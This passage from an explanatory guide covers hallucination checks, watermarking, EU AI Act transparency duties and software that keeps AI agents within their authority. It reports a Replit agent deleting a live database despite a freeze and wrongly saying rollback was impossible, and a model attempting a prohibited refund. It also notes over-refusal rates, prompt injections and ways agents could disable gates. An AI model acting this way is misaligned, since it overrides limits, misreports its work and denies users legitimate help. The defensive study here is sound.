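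An entailment check also cannot show whether an answer is complete. Suppose the customer asked how to avoid overdraft fees and the bank lets customers switch off overdrafts. An answer that mentions only the $5 limit would pass, because the software checks only the claims in the answer. To test for omissions, staff have to write down the points a good answer to each common question should cover.

The splitting step can cause errors too. If it reduces "We charge no fee if you are overdrawn by $5 or less" to "We charge no fee", the classifier will reject a correct statement.

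After the check finds an unsupported claim, the software can delete it, replace it with text from the source or ask a model to rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares these options. In one example, a claim gave the correct length of a prison sentence but an unsupported date. Deletion removed both, whereas the other methods kept the sentence length. In another, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with an accurate but irrelevant source sentence about its menu.

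Whichever of the three models was the judge, deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting, but the measured benefit of rewriting varied widely. Rewriting reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by 28.4 percentage points when Qwen was the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. A vendor's claim about such a reduction therefore means little until somebody has compared the judge's verdicts with people's.

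### Checking citations

Many products attach citations to their answers so that readers can verify them. Software can do part of this by looking up each citation in a trusted index, which catches sources that don't exist. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations appeared in court filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. It also cites a 2024 study of earlier models without such checks, in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about US federal court cases and Llama 2 on 88%. *SoK* cites another early study in which legal research tools with retrieval had hallucination rates of up to 33%, contrary to their vendors' claims.

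More recent evidence comes from programming, where models recommend packages of ready-made code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models without retrieval and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in a similar test of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%. This suggests that newer models do not necessarily invent fewer names, although the five did not include the strongest current models.

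A lookup would catch package names that a model has invented, unless an attacker had noticed that models often invent a particular name and published a malicious package under that name. The organisation therefore needs an index of sources it has approved, because a source that exists may not be trustworthy.

Even an approved source may not support the claim it is cited for. The link in the Air Canada chatbot's answer led to a page on the airline's own site that contradicted the answer. To catch this kind of error, software can run the entailment check on the cited passage alone.

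### Errors in a deployed service, and in the detectors

Measurements of hallucination in products in use are rare, partly because companies keep customers' conversations private. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field test of a deployed Korean financial service that uses retrieval. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors of some kind. Experts examined 434 of these closely and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 21.9% across all the answers.

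That estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged answers and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the answers they didn't flag. It also uses a broad definition of hallucination. Of the 224 confirmed cases, 73 contained fabricated details and 22 had wrong numbers, but 21 were off the point in some way and 11 were refusals to answer questions that could be answered from the documents. The assessors also flagged some answers because the reference documents were outdated, so the problem with the 2024 leaflet occurs in practice.

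Cho and colleagues also tested how well language models detect hallucinations. They built 808 conversations from Korean financial documents and put an error into half of them, for example by changing a number or a condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 83.9% of the errors, and 88.3% of its flags were right. GPT-5 found 77.5%, and 87.7% of its flags were right. Llama-3.1-8B found 95.8%, but only 52% of its flags were right, barely better than the 50% it would have got by flagging every conversation.

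As with the screens for harmful text, a smaller share of flags would be correct in a product that makes fewer errors. Gemini's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the answers without hallucinations. If 21.9% of answers contained a hallucination, as in the field test, about 68% of its flags would be correct. At a rate of 5%, about 28% would be, and a bank that used Gemini to block answers would withhold more than two good answers for every bad one.

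A detector trained for the task can outperform a larger general-purpose model. On a harder version of the test, which also required detectors to recognise right and wrong refusals, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% after training on similar conversations, while GPT-5 scored 85.5%. Part of this lead may come from using the same method to produce the errors in both the training data and the test.

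### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Another way to find unreliable answers is to ask the model the same question several times. If the model has no good basis for an answer, small random differences in how the software draws tokens can change the answer. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulations" for claims that are wrong and arbitrary in this way. Their method requires no source document.

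Comparing the wording of the answers would not work, because "It's $35" and "You'll pay a $35 fee" differ in wording but agree on the amount. The software therefore groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question. It then calculates the semantic entropy of a question x:

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

The sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to x belongs to group c. If the vendor doesn't disclose token probabilities, the software can estimate P(c | x) as the share of sampled answers that fall in group c. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

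Suppose the bank's assistant answers a question about the overdraft fee ten times. Six answers give $35, three give $25 and one gives $30. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the entropy is above a threshold set by the bank, the software withholds the answer or sends it for checking.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and mathematical word problems. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. This happened 79% of the time with semantic entropy and 69% with entropy based on wording, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old, and the tests used single-sentence answers without documents. For longer text, the researchers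 split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions disagreed. This also worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

To produce ten samples, the model must write ten times as much, and the samples must then be compared. The method can also group answers too strictly. In one test, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly reported high uncertainty.

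It also cannot detect a mistake that the model repeats consistently, as Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the research. Retrieval can cause such mistakes. If the 2024 leaflet is in the context, all ten samples may repeat the $50 limit, which would make the entropy zero. For a product that uses retrieval, low entropy is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

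### Declining to answer

If the documents do not contain the answer, the assistant should say so and offer to connect the customer with a colleague. Developers call this abstention. They can encourage it through training and the system prompt, or enforce it with software that withholds any answer that no passage supports or whose semantic entropy is too high. Farquhar and colleagues found that overall accuracy rose when they left out the questions with the highest entropy.

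A system that refuses too often is of little use. Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 404 of their questions. GPT-4o refused 186 times when the passages contained the answer, and answered 14 times when it should have refused. Gemini wrongly refused only 3 times but answered 44 times without the necessary evidence. Counting only false answers would make GPT-4o look much better than a customer would find it.

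Refusals can distort error rates in the same way. In the test for invented software packages, 2.15% of GPT-5.4-mini's responses contained an invented name, the lowest share of any model tested, but 5.02% of the packages it mentioned were invented, the highest share. It refused 31.5% of requests, and each refusal counted as a response without an error. A useful report therefore gives the error rate together with the refusal rate and the share of refusals that were justified.

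Developers can test abstention directly by asking about things that do not exist. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) does this with invented people and organisations that appear nowhere in the documents. One small model, Granite-4-Tiny, fabricated answers to 96.3% of these questions with about 128,000 tokens in its context. GLM-4.5 fabricated none at 32,000 tokens, though that test contained fewer questions.

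Customers' questions can also contain false assumptions. A customer who asks "When will I get my automatic refund?" assumes that refunds are automatic, and a good answer has to correct this first. Das and colleagues tested their systems on 142 questions written by legal experts and found high rates of hallucination for questions with false assumptions.

Automatic detectors are also unreliable at judging refusals. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the stronger commercial models flagged an assistant's wrongful refusals to answer, but they often flagged justified refusals as errors too. A bank that used such a detector to improve its assistant might train the assistant to guess when it should refuse.

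### Checking answers with formal logic

When the answer to a question depends on rules that interact, such as those for refund eligibility, software can translate the rules into logic and test whether the answer follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this method as Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS, describes how it works.

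Suppose that, under the bank's policy, a customer qualifies for an overdraft fee refund if and only if she has received none in the past 12 months. A language model translates the policy into variables and rules, here "qualifies if and only if earlier refunds = 0". Staff review the translation and test it on examples before the bank uses it.

When the assistant answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. By default, the software accepts a translation only if all three agree on its meaning. A solver, which is a program that works out logical consequences, then compares it with the policy M:

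- *Valid*: M and P together imply C. "This is your first refund in 12 months, so you qualify" gets this verdict.
- *Invalid*: M and P together imply that C is false, as in "You had a refund in March, but you qualify for another this June."
- *Satisfiable*: C is consistent with M and P but does not follow from them. "You were charged an overdraft fee, so you qualify" leaves out the earlier refunds. The solver returns one case in which the conclusion is true and another in which it is false.

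Other verdicts cover premises that contradict the policy and text that the models cannot translate or translate differently from each other. The solver is useful when a model's reasoning is plausible but misses an option. In one example from An and colleagues, a chatbot told a pensioner with $35.40 that she could not afford a park ticket. Two Claude models accepted this answer, but the solver found that she could by paying partly with discounted credits.

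AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper's test with 1,689 verdicts, however, the product's overall accuracy was 42.4%. It scored 99.4% on "soundness", which the researchers define as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

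| Checker | Valid statements approved | Other statements wrongly approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 of 1,131 (55.0%) | 49 of 558 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

The logic-based checker let through far fewer bad statements than the model judge, which matters most when a single one could do serious harm. But it also approved so few correct statements that an individual approval was only slightly more reliable than the model judge's. A bank that sent every unapproved answer to an employee would have to review more than five in six of the correct ones.

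The checks depend heavily on how well the policy and each answer are translated. AWS acknowledged this in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which introduced tools to help customers improve their policies. According to the product's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks also work only in US English and only on complete answers. They report problems but do not block anything, so the bank's own software has to act on the results.

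The documentation also warns that a "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables express. In its example, an answer that lets a student hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note could pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Likewise, the bank assistant's answer "This is your first refund in 12 months, so you qualify" is valid even if the customer had a refund in March, because the solver assumes the premise is true. The bank's software has to look up her refund history to check the premise.

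## How can people tell that content was generated?

A generated explanation of a bank fee can pass every accuracy check and still mislead a customer about who wrote it. Classical models don't create this problem. A credit score is a number that stays in the bank's files, and nobody mistakes it for something a person wrote or filmed. A generated letter, voice message or photograph can spread far beyond the system that made it and be mistaken for a person's work. Output classifiers don't help because they check a text's content, not its origin.

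Organisations can tell people where content came from in three ways. They can display a notice that the person in a conversation is dealing with a machine, attach a signed record to a file describing how it was made, or embed a statistical watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself. If a customer copies the assistant's answer into an email, the copied text keeps a watermark in the wording but loses the notice and any attached record.

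### Signed records of origin

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. Under this standard, an image generator saves each picture with a record of which tool made it and when. The generator computes a hash of the picture, a short string that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the picture. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with the company's private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later edits the picture, the hash no longer matches, unless the editing program supports the standard and adds its own signed entry.

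A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. Signed records are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original's record, many websites strip records from uploads, and plain text pasted into an email has no place to store one.

### How a text watermark works

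Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a widely studied text watermark in 2023. Before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to select a fraction γ of the vocabulary as "favoured". The selection looks random, but the same key and previous token always produce the same list. The software then makes the favoured tokens somewhat more likely.

Suppose a watermark triples the probability of each favoured token, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the favoured tokens had a combined probability of 50%, they now have 75%. But if the model gives "35" a 99.9% probability of being the next token, and "35" is not favoured, the favoured tokens' share rises from 0.1% to just 0.3%. The watermark therefore depends on places in the text where several words would fit.

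To test a text, a detector needs the key but not the original prompt. It reconstructs the list at each position and counts the favoured tokens. Text written without the key should contain about γT favoured tokens among T. With g favoured tokens, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

*Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this works. Each token in unwatermarked text is like a coin toss that comes up heads with probability γ, so in a long enough text the count approximately follows a normal distribution. For T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, z is 4.2. Under this approximation, unwatermarked text would score at least that high about once in 90,000 cases.

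If editing leaves 110 favoured tokens, z falls to 1.4, which unwatermarked text reaches about 8% of the time. Replacing every third token would, on average, be enough to reduce the count from 130 to 110, because each replacement disturbs both its own position and the next, whose list depends on the replaced token. Some schemes base each list on several previous tokens, which makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out. However, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that using more previous tokens makes the watermark less robust, since each edit then disturbs more positions.

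### How far to trust the test

The score also depends on the length and type of text. If 65% of tokens are favoured, z is 8.5 for a text of 800 tokens but only 1.9 for a 40-token reply about a fee. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the test has more power when the model has many plausible next words. The test is therefore weaker on an answer that mostly repeats fees and dates.

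False alarms may be more common than the formula suggests. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test's observed false positive rate consistently exceeded the theoretical rate. That paper proposes a rival test, but later work supports its finding. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), the scores of unwatermarked text departed from the normal distribution at both values of γ tested. The paper attributes this to correlations between the words a model tends to choose and the favoured lists. For example, if the key happens to put "of" on the favoured list after "because", every "because of" adds to the count, even though the repetitions are not new evidence.

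According to the formula, testing a million human-written essays and flagging those with z above 4 would produce about 32 false alarms. The service should measure the actual rate on texts known to be written by people before a school or an employer uses a flag to accuse anyone.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, uses another method. Software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament, in which scores based on the key decide each match. One version is designed to leave each token's probability unchanged on average. In a live test, Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no significant difference. The test did not measure whether the watermark survived editing.

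Later work has addressed speed and writing quality. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* replaces shuffling the vocabulary with a quicker random choice for each token, and found no significant difference in watermark strength in seven of eight comparisons. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Anthropic's plans came as marking became a legal duty in the EU.

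### What Article 50 requires

The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The article assigns some tasks to providers, which develop a system or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. It assigns other tasks to deployers, which use a system under their own authority in their work. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) and uses the amended dates.

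| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable, detectable mark in generated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them biometrically | 2 August 2026 |
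| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes and generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but gave existing generative systems only four extra months to comply with the marking duty. Since 2 December 2026, all four duties have applied to old and new systems, subject to their exceptions.

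Article 50 can also apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority.

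The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved their text in July but delayed their application until formal adoption in all languages. As of its last update on 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) includes the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

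### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" but doesn't prescribe a technique. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June 2026, gives more detail. It has a section for providers on marking and detection and a section for deployers on labels, and it offers an optional EU icon for labels.

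Under the code, providers should generally combine methods, including signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. A screenshot removes the metadata but may leave an image's watermark intact. The law firm PLMJ lists two further methods, fingerprinting and logging, that are insufficient on their own under the code. Fingerprinting, which suits images and sound, means storing a compact description of each output so that the provider can recognise a copy. Logging, which suits text better, means keeping a record of what the provider's system wrote. A log could identify even a 40-token reply, but the provider has to store its customers' text.

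Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not prove it. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (4 December 2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have recognised the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. But under the Omnibus, such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so a regulator could still find a signatory's marks inadequate. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out that companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods.

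### A chatbot, a marketing image and an edited report

If the bank has customers in the EU, it is probably the provider of an assistant it built by combining a vendor's model with its own instructions, documents and refund tool, even though the word "deployer" may seem to fit. The guidelines treat an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name as a provider. If the bank uses a vendor's finished chatbot unchanged, under the vendor's name, the vendor is the provider, but the bank should still check that the notice appears.

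The notice must reach the customer by the first interaction. According to Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*, "You are interacting with an AI system" at the top of the chat would be enough, but a line in the terms and conditions would not. The law makes an exception if the use of AI is obvious, but helpdesk chatbots generally don't qualify because customers may think a person is answering. On phone calls, the notice must be spoken.

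The duty doesn't apply when an employee uses AI to help draft a reply, then checks it and sends it himself. It isn't enough that an employee could step in. If the assistant also writes to a shop about a disputed payment, it has to disclose that it is an AI system and for whom it is acting. As the provider, the bank also has to consider the marking duty for the assistant's text. It should ask the model's vendor what marks the model already adds and test whether they survive in the assistant's short answers.

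When the bank generates a marketing image, the image tool's provider has to add the machine-readable mark. The bank has to add a visible label if the image is a deepfake, meaning realistic content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fabricated photograph of a celebrity in one of the bank's branches needs a label, but a cartoon piggy bank doesn't. A realistic picture of a family that doesn't exist is harder to classify, so the cautious choice is to label it.

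If the bank commissions an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer. The bank's designers should check that resizing or exporting the image doesn't delete its signed record. Minor cropping and colour correction of a real photograph normally count as standard editing, which is exempt from marking.

Suppose an economist at a bank uses AI to draft a report on mortgage costs for the public. The bank has to disclose the use of AI unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If the bank relies on this exception, it should record who reviewed the report and who took responsibility. An internal report doesn't need the disclosure because it isn't published to inform the public.

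The exception for reviewed text covers only the deployer's label. The provider of the drafting tool must still mark the tool's output, although the economist's edits may weaken a watermark until no detector can find it.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

The bank can therefore lawfully publish a largely generated report with no label and no detectable watermark. Content can lack a detectable mark for many other reasons. The system that generated it may predate the marking duty, or the text may be too short for the test. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. A detector that holds one company's key can't recognise another company's watermark. Platforms that only pass content on have no duty under Article 50 to preserve marks, although the Commission encourages them to.

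How much a reader can learn from a missing mark depends on how often marks survive. Suppose that half of 1,000 articles are generated and that 60% of those still carry a detectable mark. Then 200 of the 700 unmarked articles (29%) are generated. If only 20% of the marks survive, 400 of the 900 unmarked articles (44%) are generated. Nobody knows the survival rate for text found on the web, so a reader can't tell how much a missing mark should reassure her.

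Finding a watermark isn't conclusive either, because an attacker who works out the favoured lists can write text that passes the test. The presence or absence of a watermark also doesn't show whether the content is true, so a bank that receives a photographed payslip with no AI mark still has to confirm the salary with the employer.

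## How is an agent kept within its authority?

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval. It ran commands that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

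The freeze was only text in the agent's context. It may have made a destructive command less likely, but the software that ran the commands did not check for a freeze. The agent's database connection must also have permitted deletions, or the commands would have failed. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, which reveals little about the cause. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he then recovered the data himself.

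Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent that ignores a freeze during development can damage only a test copy. It also improved its rollback function and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

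An organisation can either instruct an agent to respect a limit or enforce the limit with software. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, whereas enforcement makes it impossible, provided that the software works and covers every way of taking the action. Software should therefore enforce any limit that the agent must never cross. Instructions remain useful for matters of judgement that nobody can turn into a fixed rule, such as how to answer an upset customer.

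### The policy engine as a reference monitor

Software can enforce such limits through a policy engine, which checks each tool call before it runs. Security engineers call this kind of component a reference monitor, an idea that James Anderson set out in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- The system consults it on every action, and there is no way around it.
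- Nothing that it restricts can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

In the bank's case, the payment software should accept the assistant's refunds only through the policy engine. If the assistant holds a password for the payment software, it can bypass the engine. The engine should run on a machine whose files the assistant cannot edit. The third requirement rules out a language model as the engine, since nobody can verify how a model will respond to every possible message.

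Real products can fall short of these requirements. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) examine a gate made by their company, Pheo. The gate uses fixed patterns to sort each command an agent writes into one of 33 classes, such as access to credentials, and then applies the operator's policy for that class. In one test, an agent worked with 53 published add-ons whose instructions included an action that the gate never allows without supervision. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped it every time.

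However, the gate runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there could edit the configuration file that switches the gate on. The gate signs its records so that an auditor can detect later changes, but signing them does not stop the agent from switching the gate off. Taneja and Weber accept that the gate only partly meets the requirement to be tamper-proof. They consider the first requirement met, but they concede that an agent could call a tool by a route the gate does not cover, which seems to count against that requirement.

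### A rule for refunds

The limits on the assistant's refunds have so far been in its system prompt, which the assistant may not follow. The bank can move them into a policy engine that allows a refund only if it passes all of these checks.

| Check | Where the engine finds the answer |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to the logged-in customer | The login session |
| The amount is no larger than the fee charged, and at most $50 | The account ledger |
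| The bank has not already refunded this fee | The refund records |
| The customer has had no other overdraft refund in the past year | The refund records |
| All the assistant's refunds today, including this one, stay within a daily cap | The engine's running total |

If a check fails, or the engine cannot get the information it needs, the request goes to an employee.

The engine takes every fact from the bank's systems and none from the conversation. If the model's tool call gives the fee as $50 but the ledger shows $35, the engine uses $35. A customer may convince the model that a branch manager has approved three refunds, but the engine never reads the customer's message. At worst, a hostile instruction in a payment reference can trigger a refund of a genuine fee to the customer who paid it. The rule doesn't check whether a customer deserves a refund, so the model may still give refunds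 it shouldn't, but each mistake costs the bank at most $50.

The daily cap needs more care than the other checks because the engine has to keep state, which means storing information about earlier actions. Suppose the bank sets the cap at $100 during a trial, and three customers each ask for a $35 refund one morning. Each of them owns the account, paid the fee and has had no earlier refund, so each request is acceptable by itself. An engine that examined each request in isolation would allow all three, for a total of $105. To stop the third, it needs to have recorded that the first two refunds used up $70.

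Even a running total can fail if two requests arrive at the same moment. If the second and third customers ask together, the engine may compare both requests with a total of $35 and approve both. The engine therefore has to add each amount to the total before the payment software acts. If the payment software doesn't reply, the engine should keep the amount reserved until somebody finds out whether the refund went through, because an automatic retry could pay the customer twice.

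Taneja and Weber found a similar gap in their gate, which checks one command at a time. An agent can download a script with one command, make it executable with another and run it with a third. Together, these commands run unknown code from the internet, which can't be seen from any one of them alone. The gate missed all three test cases of this kind. It caught every case that wrapped a dangerous command inside another one, and on average it caught 52% of cases across eight ways of rewriting commands. Taneja and Weber conclude that better patterns would not close the gap, because the gate would have to carry information from one command to the next.

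### Three systems that enforce such rules

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) uses typed action contracts. For each action, the developers of a business application write a contract that lists the fields a request must contain, the permission it requires, the checks on its values and the application code that will carry it out. The model sees only the actions that the current user may perform. When it proposes one, software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and validates the values before the action runs. If a user says "Update John's phone number" and three clients are called John, the software returns all three and waits for the user to choose.

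In 25 trials with GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, this system completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. Without its permission filter, validation and confirmation steps, it completed 17. The application's own access rules stopped three forbidden actions, but two changes to the wrong record went through. No access rule could have caught these mistakes, because the user was allowed to edit those records and the requests were correctly formed. The bank would have the same problem if a customer had paid two fees and the assistant refunded the wrong one.

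*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, software that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's calls. Under one rule, the agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to her. The software keeps a list of all earlier calls and their results. When the model writes a new call, the software translates the rules, the list and the proposed call into a logical formula. A solver then determines whether the agent could still comply with every rule if the call went ahead. If not, the software blocks the call and has the model write another.

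Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one case, a customer insisted on a PayPal refund for an order she had paid for by card. The system prompt prohibited this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

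In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues describe their system, LeanGuard, which adds mathematical proof. Its rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and no necessary information is missing. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that a customer has confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard also reserves budgets and single-use permissions before a tool runs, and the bank's engine should do the same to handle simultaneous refunds.

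LeanGuard's developers proved that its decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules, but not that the rules express what the organisation wants. Formal rules can differ from the intended policy, as in Agent-C's example of a shop that allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", and does not by itself check that the card belongs to the customer. Sankar and colleagues introduce LeanGuard with an example in which an injected instruction leads an unprotected agent to use an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard stops the agent because the card is not on the customer's account.

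The table compares each system with the same agent without enforcement. DTap is a collection of prompt injection attacks and ordinary tasks.

| System and test | Tasks completed, without → with | Safety result, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Action contracts, 25 trials | 17 → 23 | Wrong records changed: 2 → 0 |
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, τ-bench | 71.8% → 75.2% | Compliance: 77.4% → 100% |
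| Agent-C with GPT-5, τ-bench | 66.1% → 70.6% | Compliance: 83.7% → 100% |
| LeanGuard, five Qwen models, τ²-bench | 72.7% → 70.9% | Forbidden calls carried out: at least 33 → 0 |
| LeanGuard without permission to change anything, DTap | 53.1% → 12.5% | Successful direct attacks: 57.9% → 5.9% |

The people who built each system also tested it. The contracts test is by far the smallest, with 25 trials in a single application, so a difference of six tasks is only suggestive. Sohail and Haider also claim their system works 13 to 18 times as fast as a person, but they took the human times from industry figures. Agent-C's hostile tests have 17 cases for each business. LeanGuard's tests are larger, with 278 conversations per model in the τ²-bench set-up, but they used simulated customers and models from one family, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

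The perfect safety scores are unsurprising because the test defines a violation by the same rules that the software enforces, so any working policy engine should score 100%. Sankar and colleagues therefore also used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken the benchmark's plain-English policy. The model flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Some of the flags raised with LeanGuard were the model's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that the formal rules did not cover.

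Agent-C's gain in completed tasks does not necessarily mean that the agent helped more customers. Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent complied with the policy, so preventing violations can by itself raise the score.

None of these systems can stop an agent from doing harm through what it writes, so the bank still needs to screen and check its assistant's replies. In LeanGuard's customer service and travel tests, attacks that aimed to put something harmful in the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the system and 41.0% without it.

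### Whose permissions does the agent use?

A policy engine controls only the actions that pass through it. What else an agent can do depends on its accounts, passwords and network connections. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives official advice on these. The directorate wrote it with security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026), a US agency that took part, announced it on 1 May. The guidance describes five categories of risk.

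| Category | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of just the user's |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions once, at start-up, and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval |
| Behaviour | An agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and other agents accept it as true |
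| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can work out which one caused an error |

The privilege problem often begins with a shared account. The bank might give its assistant one login that can read every customer's records, so that it works for whoever opens the app. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy if a customer gets it to look up somebody else's balance. The bank can prevent this by having the assistant use the permissions of the customer it is serving, so that the records system itself rejects the request. The assistant should also have its own, narrower set of permissions. For example, a customer may close her account, but the assistant doesn't need to be able to close it for her. An action is then allowed only if both the customer's permissions and the assistant's include it.

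The guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent had been limited to that employee's permissions when it acted for him, the deletion would have failed. The agencies also recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs.

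An agent also needs its own identity so that records can show who was behind each action. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of which agents may do what. A useful log entry for the bank would name both the assistant and the customer it acted for.

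Credentials should also expire quickly. A stolen key that works for a year is much more useful to an attacker than one that works for five minutes and opens one customer's records. Expiry also limits the damage from outdated approvals, but it does not replace checking permissions on every call. If an employee loses access to an account at noon, an agent acting for her should not still be reading it in the afternoon because it checked her permissions at nine.

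### Sandboxes and the expired domain

In a sandbox, the agent works on its own copy of the files it needs, and the network blocks every connection the organisation has not approved. These limits hold even when the agent runs unexpected commands. Replit applies the same idea to data by separating development databases from live ones.

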